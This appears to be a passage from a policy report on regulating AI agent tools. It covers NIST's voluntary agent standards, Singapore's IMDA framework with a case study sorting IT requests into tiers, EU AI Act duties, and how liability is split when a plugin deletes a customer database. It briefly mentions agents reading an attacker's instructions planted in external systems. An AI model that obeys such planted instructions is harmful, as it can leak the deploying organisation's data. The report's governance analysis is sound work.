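Better data on tools would not show what agents use general-purpose tools for. If an agent buys shares through a browser, the only tool on record is the browser. Stein expects regulators to learn less and less about particular sectors from the method as such tools spread, and suggests monitoring public skills as well, since the purpose of a skill for filing taxes is clear even if it uses only a browser. The method would stop working if agents wrote their own tools as needed, because nobody would publish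 them.

### Rules in the United States, Singapore and the EU

NIST is taking a voluntary approach to agents. It opened a consultation in January with its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), and in February it launched a programme of standards and research, the *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST promises voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, along with support for open protocols and research on how agents prove their identity.

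*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. Commenters also agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. The responses are good evidence of what the commenters want, but many of them build or sell agents, and their agreement doesn't establish how large the threats are.

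More specific work followed in the autumn. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on identity and authorisation. These matter for oversight because an investigator has to know whose agent made a call. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents, with comments due by 18 December. It sorts attacks by their stage in a system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so it is useful for naming attacks but not for classifying tools.

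Singapore's guidance gives more detail on how to judge an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's media and technology regulator, is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It rates the use case, partly by the tools the agent has. A failure has more impact when the agent can access sensitive data, write as well as read, or take actions that are hard to reverse. Autonomy and complicated tasks make failure more likely. Access to external systems raises both impact and likelihood, because an agent can leak data to those systems and read an attacker's instructions there.

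One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can turn this into classes. Dayos, a business software firm, rated each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with an audit every two weeks |
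| 2 | 30% | Failed connections, changes to accounting categories | Diagnose the problem, then wait for an engineer's approval |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, releases of live software | Nothing |

Dayos classifies each job rather than the tool that does it. An account management tool might reset a password in Tier 1 and change an administrator's permissions in Tier 3, so a single class for the whole tool would either block the resets or allow the permission changes. The case study doesn't give error rates, so it illustrates a method but doesn't prove that the boundaries between tiers are in the right place.

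The EU AI Act, which is binding law, mostly classifies systems by their intended purpose. Under the text adopted in 2024, a system is generally high-risk if it is a safety component in certain regulated products or if its purpose falls in a listed area, such as screening job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan. The purpose that counts is the one the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

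Powerful tools such as a browser, a mailbox and a file store therefore do not make an assistant high-risk by themselves. If an employer adapts the assistant to rank job applicants, the same tools become part of a high-risk system. Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's purpose in this way becomes its provider, with duties that include managing risks, keeping technical records and designing the system so that people can oversee it. The original company would have had these duties from the start if it had advertised the assistant for ranking applicants.

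Tools play a smaller role in two other parts of the Act. A company that supplies a tool for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers that publish their tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, and this exemption would cover many authors of MCP servers. The European Commission may also consider which tools a general-purpose model can use when it decides whether the model poses a systemic risk. Makers of such models have extra duties.

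| Scheme | Force | What the duties or advice depend on |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's agent standards | Voluntary | Mainly the security of the whole system |
| IMDA's framework | Guidance | The use case, with tools as one factor |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Mainly the intended use, with separate duties for makers of general-purpose models |

A tool's class can provide facts needed under all three, such as whether an agent can make changes that are hard to undo. The class alone doesn't determine anyone's duties under any of them.

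### Who should answer for the harm

Suppose a company finds the database server from Yao and colleagues' study in a marketplace. The server asks for confirmation before deleting a database, but deletes it anyway if the application can't relay the question. The company connects the server to such an application and loses its customer records.

The server's author could have made it require an answer before deleting anything. The application's developer could have shown the question. The marketplace could have tested the server with common applications and warned about the result, and the company could have given the server a login that can't delete databases. Any of these steps would have saved the records, so each party can plausibly blame the other three.

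Anthropic argues that security is a property of the whole system, which it divides into the model, the tools, the software that runs the model, and the environment that confines it. It says the last two largely determine how much damage a failure does. This would place much of the responsibility on hosts and the companies that deploy them. Anthropic also asks NIST to describe safe defaults for tool developers and reasonable vetting for marketplaces, but warns against writing particular designs into policy too early.

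Anthropic makes models and hosts, and it runs a directory, so strict rules at almost any of these points would affect its business. But its argument about the environment has independent support. According to Yao and colleagues' study, the same request to delete the database would have prompted the user in VS Code, even though the server's code was identical.

TechNet (2026), a trade association for technology companies, rightly makes the related point that agents deal with systems beyond their developer's full control. This is a good reason for several layers of protection, but a weaker reason to excuse any one party. A plugin's author has no control over the host, and the host's developer has none over a remote plugin, so all of them could use lack of full control as a defence.

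IMDA warns that accountability can become diffuse when many parties are involved, and advises organisations to define responsibilities with their vendors. A bank can do this in its contract with a company that sells it a connector. It usually has no contract with a stranger who published a free plugin, so the bank will often bear any loss the plugin causes, whatever the guidance recommends. In November NIST still listed the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as needing clarification, and its summary doesn't mention plugin authors or marketplaces.

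One reasonable way to divide responsibility is by what each party can know and control. An author knows what the code does and can answer for a false label. A marketplace can answer for the checks it claims to have made and for how quickly it acts on a warning. A host can answer for calls it should have held, and a deployer for the accounts and data it connected. In the database example, more than one party would be at fault, which seems right because more than one made an avoidable mistake.

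### Can a tool's class carry legal weight?

The best argument for giving a tool's class legal force is that people can know the class in advance. Before connecting a tool, a company can find out whether it moves money, and an inspector can check the same fact without reconstructing a whole session. Stein likewise considers narrow tools easier to govern than general ones.

The argument against basing liability on the class alone is that the class leaves out too much of what determines the harm. Anthropic's calendar example involves a tool that many labellers would consider mild. Dayos would allow some uses of an account-management tool and forbid others. Labellers also disagree about borderline tools, and labels with a kappa of 0.42 would be a poor basis for a fine. If a high class were enough to make authors liable, they would have a reason to understate what their tools can do.

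Both arguments allow a tool's class to trigger a duty without determining who is to blame. For example, a law could require anyone who deploys a tool that can move money to keep a record of each transfer and have a person authenticate any above a certain sum. The duty would apply because of the tool's class, but whether the deployer had met it would depend on the facts of the deployment. The law could penalise tool authors for false labels but not for accurately labelling a tool as high-risk.

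Even this duty would fail if it covered only payment tools. An agent with a browser can make the same transfer through a bank's website, so developers could avoid the duty by leaving out the payment tool. The agent would then work in a less controlled setting. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could instead require human authentication for consequential actions, such as large transfers or legal registrations. A bank could apply that rule to every large transfer, whichever tool the agent used and however that tool was classified.
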